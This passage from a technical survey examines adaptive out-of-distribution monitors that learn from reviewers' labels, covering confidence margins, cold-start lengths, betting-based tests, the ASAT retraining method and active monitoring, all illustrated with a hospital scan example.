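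The factor c is the average squared weight of the labelled OOD inputs. While reviewers see every input, β is 0 and c is 1. At a miss rate of 5%, c is about 1.25 with p = 20% and about 6.3 with p = 1%. The larger value makes the margin roughly two and a half times as wide as with full review.

With c = 1, L = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the margin is 20.4 percentage points after 1,000 labelled OOD inputs, 6.6 after 10,000 and 2.1 after 100,000. Labelling ID inputs doesn't reduce it.

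### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that inputs arrive independently, that the ID and OOD distributions and their proportions stay fixed, and that extreme scores are rare in the way they are for a bell curve. The procedure also needs the reviewer's labels to be correct. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ:

- The miss rate stays at or below α at every step after a minimum number of labels.
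- The system begins accepting inputs within a time roughly proportional to 1/(γα²), where γ is the share of inputs that are OOD.
- The miss rate comes within η of the limit in a time roughly proportional to 1/(γη²), provided the estimated miss rate is by then close enough to α.

The first guarantee requires at least 173 ln(8/δ) labelled OOD inputs, or about 760 for δ = 0.1. The theoretical margin is still far too wide to accept anything with that many, so this minimum has no practical effect.

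The probability δ applies to the whole deployment. If 100 hospitals each ran the procedure with δ = 0.1, at most 10 on average would ever use a threshold with a miss rate above 5%. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) defines safety the same way for a wider class of prediction methods. It also requires the error rate to approach the limit from below as data accumulate. Without this second requirement, a system that sends every case to a doctor forever would meet the definition.

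### How long the cold start lasts

The cold start is the initial period in which a person reviews every input. It can't end until the margin itself is at most α, even if no OOD input has scored above the highest candidate threshold. With α = 0.05, L = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and c = 1, the condition ψ ≤ α becomes:

N ≥ (3 / 0.05²) × [2 ln ln(1.5N) + ln(20,000)]

The first factor is 1,200. Trying N = 17,450 gives 1,200 × (4.64 + 9.90) ≈ 17,450, so the hospital would need roughly that many labelled OOD scans before the monitor accepted any scan automatically. The theorem reserves half of δ for its time bounds, which raises the number to about 18,300.

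The experiments used a much narrower margin:

ψ = C × √( (c / N) × [ln ln(0.75cN) + ln(1/δ)] )

Vishwakarma and colleagues set C to 0.5, and Yamada and colleagues raised it to 0.65 to allow for changes in the scoring function. With C = 0.65 and δ = 0.1, the condition becomes N ≥ 169 × [ln ln(0.75N) + 2.30], so N must be at least about 700. With C = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the values used in the 2024 experiments, N must be at least about 330.

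Reviewers also have to read all the ID inputs that arrive in the meantime, so the total depends on how rare OOD inputs are:

| Margin | OOD labels needed | Inputs reviewed if 20% are OOD | If 1% are OOD | If 0.1% are OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical, δ = 0.1 | 17,450 | 87,000 | 1.7 million | 17 million |
| Tuned, C = 0.65, δ = 0.1 | 700 | 3,500 | 70,000 | 700,000 |
| Tuned, C = 0.5, δ = 0.2 | 330 | 1,700 | 33,000 | 330,000 |

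At 100 scans a day with 1% OOD, the cold start would last about 48 years with the theoretical margin and almost two years with the tuned margin in the second row. Patients would be safe throughout, but doctors would save no time. The procedure begins by reviewing 100% of inputs, so a hospital that capped reviews at 5%, as Ye and colleagues do, couldn't run it.

A stricter limit makes the cold start, the wait before the system starts accepting inputs, much longer. Yamada and colleagues measured this in a simulation where 20% of inputs were OOD. Their system also updates the scoring function, but here the function could only rescale a single number, so the simulation in effect tested the threshold. The cold start lasted 209 inputs with a 20% limit, 672 with 10%, 2,534 with 5% and 66,004 with 1%. Going from 5% to 1% made it 26 times as long, close to the factor of 25 expected if its length is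 proportional to 1/α², where α is the limit.

Raising p from 5% to 40% did not change the length of the cold start, because random checks begin only when the monitor accepts something. The total number of labels rose from about 36,000 to 60,000 over 100,000 inputs, while final acceptance rates stayed between 86.8% and 87.5%. Sparse random checks therefore needed far fewer labels for nearly the same acceptance rate in this simulation, where the OOD inputs didn't change.

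### How far to trust the tuned margin

No proof supports the tuned margin. Vishwakarma and colleagues chose its constants by simulating 100 runs of 10,000 fair coin tosses and looking for values that kept the average failure rate below 5%. A fair coin is a demanding test in one respect, because its results vary more than those of an event that happens 5% of the time.

In other respects the test was easier than real use. It measured how often the margin failed at a given number of tosses, which can be much lower than the chance that it fails at some point in a run. The tosses were independent, and the test involved estimating one quantity instead of a miss rate at each of many thresholds. The tuned margin also allows automatic acceptance after 330 or 700 OOD labels, but the theorem takes effect only at 760 for δ = 0.1. A hospital using the tuned margin would be relying on simulations and benchmark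 results.

The theoretical margin, however, is much wider than it needs to be. If the hospital picked one threshold in advance and checked it only once, 45 OOD scans without a miss would show with 90% confidence that its miss rate was below 5%, since 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1. Part of the difference between 45 and 17,450 comes from checking many thresholds at all times, and part from a formula that doesn't account for how little an estimate varies when misses are rare.

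### A shorter cold start with a proof

Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, avoid much of this cost with a test that works like a series of bets. They developed it for error rates in general, with a cutoff for a language model's safety classifier as one example. For a monitor under full review, it would work as follows for each candidate threshold:

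1. Start with a wealth of 1 and choose a stake s before seeing the next label.
2. For each labelled OOD input below the candidate, multiply the wealth by 1 + 0.05s.
3. For each one above it, which would have been a miss, multiply the wealth by 1 − 0.95s.
4. Treat the candidate as safe once its wealth reaches 1/δ, or 10 for δ = 0.1.

If the candidate's true miss rate is 5% or more, these bets don't make money on average. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 10 is then at most 10%, however long the test runs, so the test is valid at all times.

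The system works down from the highest candidate and stops at the first one that hasn't passed, so it doesn't need to divide δ among 1,000 candidates. To reach any unsafe threshold, it would first have to pass the highest unsafe one by mistake, so limiting the chance of that one mistake is enough. The same argument applies to the margin of Vishwakarma and colleagues, because their estimate also falls as the threshold rises. Dropping the factor of 1,000 would cut their theoretical cold start from 17,450 OOD labels to about 9,000.

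With a stake of 0.5, the betting test needs 94 OOD inputs without a miss to approve a threshold. That means reviewing about 470 inputs if 20% are OOD, 9,400 if 1% are, and 94,000 if 0.1% are. Each miss cancels the progress from about 26 OOD inputs that were caught. But a fixed stake of 0.5 can't approve a threshold whose miss rate is above 3.7%, because the losses outweigh the gains. Smaller stakes can approve thresholds with miss rates closer to the 5% limit, but they take longer to approve the first one. The system can change its stake over time as long as it doesn't use the next label to do so.

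After the cold start, the inverse-probability weights slow the test. With p = 20%, a single miss can count five times, and the largest safe stake falls from 1.05 to 0.20. Xu and colleagues let the probability of review vary between inputs, as long as it never falls below a set minimum. In their experiments, this produced more useful predictions than simple baselines did, with fewer labels. They didn't test it on an OOD monitor, and their proof assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same.

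### Results when the OOD inputs stay the same

Vishwakarma and colleagues used the tuned margin in all their experiments, with α = 5%, δ = 0.2 and p = 20%. In the synthetic tests they drew scores from two bell curves, centred on 5.5 for ID and −6 for OOD, each with a standard deviation of 4. They ran each method ten times on 100,000 inputs.

The fixed threshold, which accepts 95% of ID inputs, far exceeded the 5% limit on misses. The adaptive threshold stayed below the limit and moved close to the best possible setting, which accepts about 89% of ID inputs. Results on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern. The experiments also used CIFAR-100 as ID data. They covered six scoring functions, and the acceptance rate the system could reach depended on which one it used.

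The synthetic results match the cold-start calculation well:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Inputs before the first automatic acceptance | OOD inputs among them | Inputs before the miss rate stayed within 2.5 points of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 | 37,534 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 | 32,473 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 | 17,312 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 | 6,500 |

The cold start took about 354 OOD inputs in every case, slightly more than the formula's 330. Getting closer to the limit took much longer and varied more between runs. With 20% OOD inputs, coming within one point of the limit took 40,240 inputs on average, with a standard deviation of 37,751.

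These tests provide little evidence about whether the margin needs to hold at all times. A simpler margin based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid only for a single check, also kept the miss rate below 5%, though it approached the best threshold more slowly. Ten runs are too few to estimate how often a margin fails when failures are supposed to be rare.

### When the OOD inputs change

The theorem no longer applies if new kinds of OOD input arrive. A change in the ID inputs is less dangerous. When Vishwakarma and colleagues moved the ID scores closer to the OOD scores, the acceptance rate fell but the miss rate did not change. Doctors would have more scans to read, but the monitor would miss no more strokes than before.

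To test a change in the OOD inputs, they moved the centre of the OOD scores from −6 to −5 at step 50,000. In the benchmark version, with CIFAR-10 as ID data, the OOD images changed from handwritten digits, house numbers and textures to everyday objects and scenes, which are harder to tell from the ID photographs. The miss rate rose above 5% for a time, then came back down as the threshold adapted. The fixed threshold missed more OOD inputs than the adaptive one.

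Yamada and colleagues ran the 2024 method as a baseline. It exceeded the limit when the OOD inputs became harder to recognise, but not when they became easier. In the second case the old threshold was stricter than necessary, so the system accepted fewer inputs than it could have but was no less safe.

### Keeping only recent labels

Old labels make the system slower to adapt after a change. If reviewers labelled 10,000 OOD inputs before a new disease appeared, the first 100 scans of that disease make up only 1% of the record. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore calculate the estimate and the margin from a window of the most recent OOD labels, such as the last 5,000. A shorter window drops old cases sooner, but the margin can't shrink below its value for a full window.

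The bell curves give an estimate of the size of this trade-off. At a 5% miss rate, moving the OOD centre from −6 to −5 lowers the best possible acceptance rate from 89% to 84%. The table uses the tuned margin from the 2024 experiments, assumes that 20% of inputs are OOD, and ignores random variation.

| OOD labels kept | Smallest margin | Inputs after the change before the miss rate is back to 5% | Acceptance rate reached in the end |
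|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 5,000 | 1.5 points | about 7,500 | 79% |
| Latest 10,000 | 1.1 points | about 26,000 | 81% |
| All | keeps shrinking | about 130,000 | approaches 84% |

In all three cases, the miss rate jumps to around 6% or 7% at the change and then declines. With δ = 0.1 and 1,000 candidates, the theoretical margin is 9.3 percentage points for the 5,000-label window and 6.6 for the 10,000-label window, so no threshold could meet a 5% limit with either. Any window shorter than about 17,450 labels has the same problem, so the successful experiments with windows depend on the tuned margin.

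A window with a fixed number of OOD labels also covers a longer period when OOD inputs are rarer. The last 5,000 OOD labels come from about 25,000 inputs if 20% are OOD, but from 500,000 if 1% are. At 100 scans a day, 500,000 inputs would take almost 14 years to collect, so the window would give the hospital little protection against a disease that appeared last month.

### Restarting after a change

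A safer response to a change is to empty the window and begin a new cold start. When Vishwakarma and colleagues tried this, the miss rate and the acceptance rate both fell to zero as soon as the system detected the change, then rose gradually. With a 5,000-label window, the system detected the change early but never reached the best threshold. Without a window, it detected the change late and recovered slowly. They considered a 10,000-label window a good compromise.

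Restarting protects only the inputs that arrive after detection. The paper's test signals a change when the estimated miss rate at the previous step's threshold, minus the margin, exceeds the limit. Taken literally, this could almost never happen, because the system had just chosen that threshold to keep the estimate plus the margin within the limit, and with p = 20% and 5,000 labels, one new label changes the estimate by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The experiments did detect changes, so the code probably makes a different comparison. A hospital could test new labels against a threshold that it set earlier and kept fixed for this purpose.

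Another way to deal with change is to measure the error rate only on recent inputs. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a system that gets labels for a uniform random sample from a window of recent inputs and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the window's average error. Because the sample is uniform, the bound needs few assumptions about how the inputs have changed. But if 1% of scans are OOD, 1,000 labels include only about 10 OOD scans, which is too few even for the single check described earlier. That check needs 45 to support a 5% limit on the miss rate.

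## How can the detector be retrained on the inputs it has met?

Moving the threshold helps little when ID and OOD inputs get similar scores. If the two sets of scores form bell curves of equal width, the best acceptance rate at a 5% miss rate depends only on the distance between their centres. It is 26% when the centres are one standard deviation apart, 64% at two, 91% at three and 99% at four. The hospital example, with centres at 3 and 4, is the 26% case, and more labels won't raise that rate unless the scoring function changes.

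Rescaling the scores doesn't help either. Doubling every score, for example, keeps the inputs in the same order, so the tradeoff between misses and false alarms doesn't change. A useful update has to reorder the inputs, so that stroke scans that used to rank above healthy scans now rank below them. This requires information that the old score left out. The classifier's features often contain that information, which is why distance-based scores worked much better than the energy score on Gutbrod and colleagues' brain scans.

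### Training a new score on confirmed OOD inputs

In *Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) train a small two-layer network to produce the score. Their system, ASAT (adaptive scoring, adaptive threshold), feeds this network the features from the classifier's second-to-last layer. The classifier doesn't change, so its answers stay the same and each retraining takes little compute.

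The detector is retrained on the OOD inputs that reviewers have identified so far and a fixed set of ID inputs from before deployment. Ideally, training would find the score and threshold that accept the most ID inputs while missing at most 5% of OOD inputs. But neural networks learn through many small adjustments, and a small adjustment usually moves no input across the threshold. The counts of misses and acceptances then stay the same, so training can't use them to choose the next adjustment.

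ASAT therefore replaces each yes-or-no count with a smooth one. An input with score g(x) counts as accepted to the degree

1 / (1 + exp(−50 × (g(x) − λ)))

An input that scores 0.1 above the threshold λ counts as 0.99, one that scores 0.01 above it as 0.62, and one that scores 0.01 below it as 0.38. Small changes in the scores now change the totals. Training looks for the network and threshold that minimise

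1.5 × smoothed miss rate − smoothed acceptance rate

The factor of 1.5 means that a 2-point fall in the miss rate is worth up to 3 points of acceptance. Nothing in the formula keeps the miss rate below 5%. With the hospital's overlapping bell curves, and no change to the scores, it would choose a threshold of about 3.9 and miss 18% of OOD scans. ASAT discards the threshold found in training for this reason and calculates another. The full cycle is:

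1. Collect labels until there are enough new OOD inputs for a round of training. The main experiments with unchanging OOD inputs required 100 for each of the first 20 rounds, 500 for each of the next 20, and 1,000 after that.
2. Train a new scoring function and discard its threshold.
3. Calculate the lowest safe threshold for the new function, using the weighted miss-rate estimate and a confidence margin like that of Vishwakarma and colleagues.
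4. Measure how many of the fixed ID inputs the new function accepts at that threshold, and compare this with the current function at its own threshold.
5. Replace the current function if the new one is better by more than a set margin. Otherwise keep it and update only its threshold.

If 20% of inputs are OOD, this schedule leads to fewer than 50 rounds of training in 100,000 inputs.

### The test a new score has to pass

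The comparison in step 4 is fair in one respect, because each function uses the threshold that its own miss-rate estimate allows. The new function replaces the old one if

new acceptance rate − 2ζ > old acceptance rate, where ζ = √(ln(2/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of fixed ID inputs and δ is the allowed probability of error. With δ = 0.1 and 10,000 ID inputs, the new function has to accept 3.5 percentage points more than the old one. With 1,000 ID inputs it has to accept 10.9 points more, so a function that already accepts 90% could never be replaced. An earlier version of the paper has a plus sign in front of 2ζ, which would allow a function that looked slightly worse to replace the current one.

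ASAT measures the new function's acceptance rate on the same fixed ID inputs that it trains the function to accept. A function that fits these inputs too closely could pass the test and then accept fewer new scans than expected. This would waste doctors' time without putting patients at risk, since the threshold depends only on OOD labels.

Those ID inputs also never change. When a doctor clears a flagged scan as ordinary, the method does not use that label for training or for setting the threshold. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the monitor starts flagging healthy scans from it, doctors can clear hundreds of them without making the next one any more likely to pass. Adding cleared scans to the ID set would be an obvious extension.

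### Why the guarantee applies to another version

Reusing labels is more dangerous for OOD inputs. Training lowers the scores of the OOD inputs that reviewers have labelled. If ASAT estimates the miss rate from those same inputs, it is likely to find fewer misses than it would among new ones. For example, a network might miss 1% of the stroke scans it trained on and 8% of later ones. An estimate based only on the training scans would make its threshold look safer than it is.

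Abbas and colleagues measured a related effect in their factory detector, which inspectors correct by adding falsely flagged products to its stored normal examples. When the researchers tested a corrected detector on the images it had just stored, its AUROC rose towards 100% because it had memorised them. On separate images, correction made some detectors slightly worse, which testing only on the stored images would have missed.

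Yamada and colleagues originally stated their guarantee for ASAT in general. In a later version of the paper they restrict it to a variant that they call calibration-safe, which keeps training and testing apart:

1. Train a new function on the labels collected so far, but leave the old function and its threshold in charge.
2. As new inputs arrive, have the new function score them in the background.
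3. Estimate the new function's miss rate from labels that reviewers gave after the training ended.
4. Put the new function to use only when one of its thresholds passes the safety check.

The old function still determines which inputs reviewers see, but inverse-probability weighting corrects for this, whatever scores the new function gives. The random checks that reveal the current monitor's misses can also be used to test a replacement before anyone relies on it.

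The proof also has to cover an unlimited number of replacements, so it assigns the k-th function a failure probability of δ/(2k²). For δ = 0.1, that is 5% for k = 1 and 0.05% for k = 10. The sum over all functions is about 8%, so if the reviewers' labels are correct and the OOD inputs don't change, the miss rate stays within the limit throughout the deployment with a probability of at least 90%.

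The drawback is a long wait before each replacement. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, δ = 0.1 and a 5% limit, the proven margin requires at least 31,000 OOD labels after training for the first replacement and about 37,000 for the tenth. A hospital that sees one OOD scan a day would wait 85 years for the first. The tuned margin would require about 700 labels. Early on, every 100 labels trigger a new round, so seven newer functions would be ready before the first could enter service.

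Yamada and colleagues tested a practical version of the method instead of the calibration-safe variant. They estimated the miss rate from all labels, including those used for training, used new functions immediately, and relied on the tuned margin instead of the proven one. They present the results as empirical evidence for this version and say they can't yet explain why reusing the labels works so well. One likely reason is that the network is small and takes fixed features as input, so it has limited capacity to memorise thousands of examples. That might not hold for a larger network or for a hospital with 100 confirmed OOD scans.

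### What ASAT achieved on CIFAR-10

The main experiments used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD images came either from CIFAR-100 alone or from a mixture of CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet (everyday objects) and Places365 (photographs of scenes). One input in five was OOD, the limit on misses was 5%, and each result is the average of five runs. ASAT started with either the energy score or the distance to the nearest stored examples, and was compared with the same score using either a fixed or an adaptive threshold.

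The fixed threshold accepted 95% of ID images and had a very high miss rate. Both adaptive systems kept the miss rate below 5% in all four combinations of starting score and OOD images. ASAT eventually accepted more ID images than any threshold on the original score could have at a 5% miss rate. When both adaptive systems started with the energy score, ASAT's acceptance rate ended up over 40% higher than the other system's.

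That figure depends as much on the energy score as on ASAT. The small network learns from scratch, so it should reach about the same acceptance rate whatever score the system began with. The gain is therefore largest where the original score was poorest, and a hospital that already has a good distance-based score should gain less.

ASAT started more slowly because its margin has to allow for changes in the scoring function. On the same synthetic bell curves, its cold start lasted 2,534 inputs, compared with 1,770 for the threshold-only method. In the image experiments, ASAT's acceptance rate was lower at first but later rose above that of the threshold-only method.

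Yamada and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier of the same size on the labels collected so far to sort images into ID and OOD. It could tell the two apart but exceeded the 5% limit by a wide margin. Retraining without a separate safety check on the threshold was therefore unsafe in this test. The comparison isn't quite even, because the ordinary classifier received no random checks and had less chance to learn from its misses.

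The advantage over the threshold-only method held for several other starting scores, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, and for ImageNet-1K, where the features came from a vision transformer. In a separate test, retraining more often led to faster adaptation and a better final acceptance rate, but it took more computing time and widened the margin.

### After the OOD inputs change

A score trained on one kind of OOD input can be worse than the original score at recognising another. Yamada and colleagues tested this by switching the OOD images from Places365 to CIFAR-100 halfway through a stream of 100,000. The miss rate rose above the 5% limit for both adaptive systems, and it rose further for ASAT, whose scoring function had specialised in scenes. ASAT then brought its miss rate back under the limit, and it accepted more ID images than the threshold-only method both before and after the change.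 ASAT didn't exceed the limit when the OOD images became easier to recognise.

The published curves probably understate the peak miss rate. Each point is an average over the previous 50,000 inputs, which Yamada and colleagues describe as a more optimistic measure. If the miss rate were 30% for 2,000 inputs and 4% for the other 48,000, the average would be 5.0% and the curve would only just reach the limit. In a hospital where 20% of scans are OOD, the monitor would accept 120 of the 400 OOD scans among those 2,000 inputs.

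To handle change, ASAT trains and tests on only the most recent OOD labels. Tests with windows of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 labels showed the same trade-off between fast recovery and a high final acceptance rate as when only the threshold moves. The calibration-safe variant wouldn't prevent the initial rise, because its proof assumes that the OOD inputs don't change.

### Changing scores without retraining

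A monitor can also use reviewers' labels without training anything. In CHILD, the system of Ye and colleagues for medical images, each reviewed image goes into a store of confirmed ID or confirmed OOD examples. A later image's score changes as follows:

new score = old score + 0.08 × (D + H)

D is the image's similarity to the nearest confirmed ID example minus its similarity to the nearest confirmed OOD example. If either similarity is at least 0.8, H is +1 when the ID example is closer and −1 when the OOD example is closer. Otherwise, H is 0. For example, a scan with a similarity of 0.9 to a confirmed stroke (OOD) and 0.6 to a confirmed healthy scan (ID) has D = −0.3 and H = −1, so its score falls by 0.104. Without H, it would fall by 0.024. Leaving H out raised the average miss rate from 60.3% to 66.0%, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from images that closely resemble a reviewed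 one.

The new label affects the next image without a round of training. But CHILD has no mechanism for keeping the miss rate below a limit, and its miss rate of 60.3% is far above 5%.

Abbas and colleagues found that editing a detector's stored examples fixed false alarms much better than misses. They started with detectors built from only ten images of normal products. Adding falsely flagged products to the store closed a median of 66% of the gap to a fully trained detector and significantly improved results in 12 of 15 product categories. Deleting stored examples that resembled missed defects had almost no effect, and keeping a separate store of known defects also failed. Misses are the more serious mistake for a safety monitor, so these results favour a trained score over edits to a store of normal examples.

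### Active monitoring: an earlier framework

Four years before ASAT, Lukina and colleagues built a framework called active monitoring, which updates a monitor and also trains a copy of the classifier on new classes. The monitor checks whether an input looks typical of the class the classifier assigned to it, so it can catch new classes and some ordinary errors, such as an Alzheimer's scan labelled healthy that looks unlike other healthy scans.

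To set up the monitor, the system takes the features of the training images in each class, reduces them to fewer numbers and groups them into clusters. One class can have several clusters, as healthy scans might if they come from two types of scanner. For each cluster, the system records the centre c and the radius r of the box around it in every dimension. The distance of an input with features p from a cluster is

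distance = the largest value of |cᵢ − pᵢ| / rᵢ over all dimensions i

Dividing by the radius puts all dimensions on the same scale. For a cluster with centre (2, 5) and radii (1, 2), an input at (2.5, 8.2) is 0.5 radii away in one dimension and 1.6 in the other, so its distance is the larger value, 1.6. If the class has several clusters, the monitor uses the distance to the nearest one. It flags the input when this distance exceeds the class's threshold, which starts at 1. A large distance means an unusual input, so the negative of the distance serves as the score.

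A reviewer then names the true class of the flagged input, and the answer determines what the system may update.

**The classifier was right.** The warning was a false alarm. If fewer than 90% of the monitor's recent warnings have been correct, the system recalculates the cluster centres and raises the threshold for that class:

new threshold = old threshold + (distance − old threshold) × (s\* / s)

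s is the number of labelled examples collected for the class, and s\* is the number the system needs before it learns a new class. For a threshold of 1, a distance of 1.6 and a ratio s\*/s of 0.5, the new threshold is 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3. The ratio shrinks as examples accumulate, so a single odd input gradually has less influence. As written, the formula has no upper limit on the ratio. If s were half of s\*, the ratio would be 2 and the threshold would rise to 2.2, well above the distance of 1.6 that caused the change.

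When the classifier is wrong, the input either belongs to a new class or comes from a known class that the classifier confused with another. The system stores the example and retrains a copy of the classifier once it has s\* examples of a new class, or once the copy's accuracy falls below 95% of the original's. It replaces the copy's final layer with one that has an output for every class, trains the copy on the enlarged dataset, and builds clusters for the new class with a threshold of 1.

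The threshold rule can only make the monitor more permissive. A false alarm happens only when an input's distance exceeds the threshold, so each correction raises the threshold. No rule lowers it after a miss, and misses would go undetected anyway because reviewers see only flagged inputs. If a few unusual healthy scans raise the threshold for "healthy" from 1 to 1.3, the monitor will no longer flag a stroke scan at a distance of 1.2.

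### How active monitoring performed

Lukina and colleagues tested the framework on five image datasets. Each classifier began with about half of the classes, and the stream contained all of them, so about half of the first inputs belonged to classes it didn't know. The labeling budget was 5% of the dataset, or 10% for handwritten characters. They compared their monitor with three others in the same framework: one that checks whether features fall inside the boxes, one that flags inputs when the top-class probability is below 0.9, and one that flags at random. The table shows precision, the share of warnings that were correct, averaged over five runs.

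| Images | Classes at start / in total | Label budget | Active monitoring | Boxes | Top-class probability | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 5 / 10 | 3,000 | 81% | 60% | 71% | 48% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 5 / 10 | 3,000 | 74% | 54% | 70% | 50% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 5 / 10 | 2,500 | 75% | 61% | 53% | 41% |
| German traffic signs | 22 / 43 | 1,960 | 67% | 70% | 75% | 29% |
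| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 24 / 47 | 11,280 | 81% | 71% | 69% | 39% |

Active monitoring had the highest precision on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, traffic signs, both the top-class probability and the boxes had higher precision. In a 2023 extended version of the paper, Lukina and colleagues explain that new signs can be very close to known ones once the monitor has learned most of the classes. The same difficulty would arise in a hospital where each new disease resembles several known ones.

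Precision stayed below the 90% target in every average, so the condition for raising thresholds was probably met during much of each run. High precision also limited what the system learned, because a cautious monitor collects fewer examples of new classes. On handwritten characters, active monitoring learned 42 of the 47 classes, while all three alternatives, including the one that flagged at random, learned all 47.

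These precision figures would be far lower if new classes were rare. When half of all inputs are novel, a precision of 81% means the monitor is about 4.3 times as likely to flag a novel input as a familiar one. At the same ratio, if only 1% of inputs were novel, only about 4% of its warnings would be correct. The monitor would then fall far short of its 90% target and keep raising its thresholds, even though it was no worse at telling novel inputs from familiar ones.

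Active monitoring also used fewer labels over time, and it used the fewest on every dataset except the traffic signs. The monitor based on top-class probability tended to use more. Lukina and colleagues suspect this was because the retrained classifier was less confident about classes it had learned from few examples.

Their accuracy figures support that explanation. The next table compares the adapted classifier with one trained on all classes from the start and gives the average time for each kind of update on a laptop processor.

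| Images | Accuracy, all classes from the start | Accuracy, adapted | Retrain classifier | Rebuild monitor | Adjust monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 97% | 26 s | 59 s | 39 s |
| Clothing | 91% | 79% | 19 s | 45 s | 59 s |
| Everyday photographs | 79% | 54% | 257 s | 2,477 s | 40 s |
| Traffic signs | 88% | 87% | 228 s | 194 s | 19 s |
| Handwritten characters | 86% | 71% | 360 s | 347 s | 82 s |

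The adapted classifier nearly matched full training on digits and traffic signs but was 25 points worse on everyday photographs. Lukina and colleagues intend it only to assist the monitor, and the original classifier stays in place. The update times are acceptable if the old monitor keeps running during the update. For everyday photographs, retraining the classifier and rebuilding the monitor took a total of about 46 minutes, mostly because of the method used to reduce the number of features.

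The 2023 version also makes the classifier easier to monitor. Training rewards the network both for correct answers and for packing each class's features closely around their cluster centres, so that inputs from new classes are more likely to fall outside the clusters. The weight on packing is 0.9 when accuracy is 100%, about 0.68 at 95%, and zero at a chosen floor of 90%, so training returns to the original task when accuracy drops. With this change, the system learned 42 classes of traffic sign instead of 37, at the same precision of 67%. Precision rose by one point on both digits and clothing.

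### What each system assumes and controls

ASAT uses a reviewer's time to let ordinary inputs through while keeping misses within a limit, whereas active monitoring uses it to keep warnings accurate and learn the names of new classes.

| | ASAT | Active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's answer | ID or OOD | The true class |
| Inputs reviewed | All flagged inputs and a random share of the rest | Flagged inputs only |
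| Parts updated | Scoring function and threshold | Clusters, class thresholds and a copy of the classifier |
| Response to a false alarm | None | The threshold may rise |
| Response to a miss | The threshold may rise to catch similar inputs | None, because the miss stays hidden |
| Target | Miss rate of at most 5% | Precision of at least 90% |
| Proof | Only for the calibration-safe variant, with unchanging OOD inputs | None |

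ASAT and active monitoring both assume that reviewers answer correctly and immediately, and both need access to the classifier's features. ASAT also needs a large set of ID inputs and enough OOD inputs to complete its cold start. Active monitoring can start on the first day, but it needs enough examples of each new class to retrain on. Its rule requires about 300 for handwritten digits and 50 for everyday photographs, and a hospital might wait years for even 50 scans of a rare disease.

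ASAT controls the more relevant quantity for a safety monitor, since a monitor with high precision can still miss most OOD inputs. Active monitoring could gain some of the same protection if reviewers also checked a random sample of accepted inputs. Those checks would allow the system to estimate how many OOD inputs it misses, and would provide grounds for lowering a threshold as well as raising it.

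### Teaching the classifier and the monitor together

Once doctors have labelled enough stroke scans, the hospital may want the classifier to diagnose strokes instead of referring every one to a doctor. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* describes training a classifier and an OOD detector from the same labels. But changing the classifier also changes the features that the monitor depends on.

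Researchers in continual learning study how a network can learn new classes without forgetting old ones. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, tested more than 450 pairings of a continual-learning method with an OOD detector. They warn that techniques for preserving old knowledge can significantly alter the features detectors rely on. They also cite earlier evidence that OOD detection gets worse as the classifier's accuracy falls. This fits the decline in precision that Lukina and colleagues saw as their classifiers learned more classes.

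Learning new classes worsens OOD detection mainly for the older ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026) taught a classifier groups of image classes one after another, then tested its OOD detection on each group. It wrongly flagged known images as OOD much more often when they came from groups learned early. In the hospital, a monitor might flag healthy and Alzheimer's scans more often after the classifier learned to recognise strokes, even though those scans hadn't changed.

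Lukina and colleagues reduce forgetting by keeping some of the old training data and mixing it into each round of retraining. Udayangani and colleagues point out that privacy rules and limited memory can make this impossible. They instead use a final layer in which each part responds only to a narrow range of feature values, with narrower ranges for older classes, so that learning a new class disturbs the old ones less. This reduced the bias against older classes without using stored images. ASAT avoids forgetting by never changing the classifier, but its strokes always remain OOD and a doctor has to read each one.

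Teaching the classifier a new class also changes which inputs count as OOD, so the old miss-rate estimate no longer applies. Suppose reviewers have labelled 1,000 OOD scans, and the monitor would miss 10 of the 800 strokes and 30 of the 200 scans of other diseases. Its miss rate is 4%. When strokes become a known class, only the other 200 scans are still OOD, and the miss rate among them is 15%. The monitor detects those diseases as well as before, but its miss rate now exceeds a 5% limit, and 200 labels are too few to set a new threshold even with the tuned margin. The hospital would have to return to full review or keep using the old classifier and monitor while it collected more labels. It would also need to have kept the scans and their diagnoses, because the retrained classifier produces new features and the old scores can't be reused.

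## What can a monitor learn from new inputs without labels?

Doctors can label only some of a hospital's scans, but the monitor scores all of them. Test-time adaptation updates a monitor from unlabelled inputs, usually by treating the system's own guesses, called pseudo-labels, as if they were a reviewer's answers. Other methods use unlabelled inputs to detect a change in the stream, then try to recalibrate the monitor.

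### Why ID data are not enough

As explained earlier, ID data alone don't reveal how closely the OOD inputs will resemble them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), which follows a 2022 paper on the same question, studies this difficulty formally. It asks when a learner with enough examples can get close to the best possible detector, and proves that in several scenarios it can't, though it notes that some conditions of these theorems may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of success. Roughly, this definition allows the number of examples a learner needs to vary from case to case, instead of requiring one number to suffice for all.

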